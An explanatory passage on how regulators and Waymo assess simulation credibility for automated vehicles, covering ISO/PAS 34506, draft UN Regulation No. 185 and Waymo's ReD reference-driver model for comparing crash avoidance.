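Regulators are starting to accept simulation as safety evidence, so they need a way to judge whether a simulator is good enough. ISO (2026) published a specification, ISO/PAS 34506, on 7 October with criteria and procedures for assessing a *virtual test environment* (the whole simulation set-up) in both open and closed loop. ISO intends it for developers, testing organisations and regulators.

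Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work on the standard. Its assessment has three levels: how well the simulation environment performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. The third level matters for simulated road users because traffic good enough to rank two planners may be useless for estimating a crash rate.

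The published scope sets no separate requirement for behaviour models. It excludes the validation of individual simulation models, such as sensor and vehicle-dynamics models, and this exclusion presumably covers behaviour models too. An assessor could still notice unrealistic traffic when comparing the whole environment with real driving. But in the cut-in example, an environment whose drivers never cut in might match nearly all recorded encounters and still miss 20 out of 21 crashes.

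Demand for such assessments will probably grow. The United Nations has drafted Regulation No. 185, on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. According to Highways News, it requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and to show that their test environments are credible and fit for purpose. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of the parties do, so Highways News was premature in describing it as already adopted. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a parallel draft global regulation that also has a section on the credibility of simulation, track and road tests. Under that draft, the software must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

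### Waymo's reference driver

To apply that rule, a tester needs a model of a competent and careful human driver, which serves a different purpose from the simulated traffic. In the cut-in example, the policy crashes in 2% of forced cut-ins. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often a careful person in the ego vehicle's place would crash. If that rate is 5%, the software is better than the person, and if it is 0.5%, the software is much worse.

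Regulators already use such models. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, describes UN Regulation No. 157, a 2021 regulation for automated motorway driving. The regulation uses two driver models to identify crashes that the automated system should be able to prevent.

Waymo (2026) introduced its own model, ReD (short for Reference Driver), in June, after joint research with Delft University of Technology. An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, estimated when an attentive driver would start to respond to a threat, while ReD models the whole response. It updates its estimate of what other road users intend as the situation develops, allows for uncertainty, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It can also slow down early to avoid a conflict. ReD is based on active inference, a theory that treats human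 driving as an attempt to minimize surprise.

In a test, ReD and Waymo's software each face the same conflict, and Waymo compares how well they avoid the crash. Waymo (2022) had already described such tests, in which another road user causes the conflict, for example by running a red light or suddenly changing lanes. That road user needs a separate model, because a simulator that used ReD for every other car would contain only careful, competent drivers. It would hardly ever produce a forced cut-in and would report about one crash in the example instead of 21. Conversely, a model that reproduced the full range of human drivers, including distracted and drunk ones, would simulate traffic well but set too low a standard for the software.

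Waymo suggests that researchers could extend ReD to other behaviour, including interactions between road users, which would bring it closer to a traffic model. ReD is currently a benchmark that Waymo helped to build and uses to assess its own software. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can check whether the reference driver is too easy to beat.

A good reference driver does not make up for every flaw in simulated traffic. The reference driver and the software face the same simulated cut-ins, so if cut-ins are too frequent, both crash too often by the same factor, and the comparison within that type of conflict stays fair. But if the simulated drivers leave too much room, both may avoid every crash, and the test will show no difference between them.
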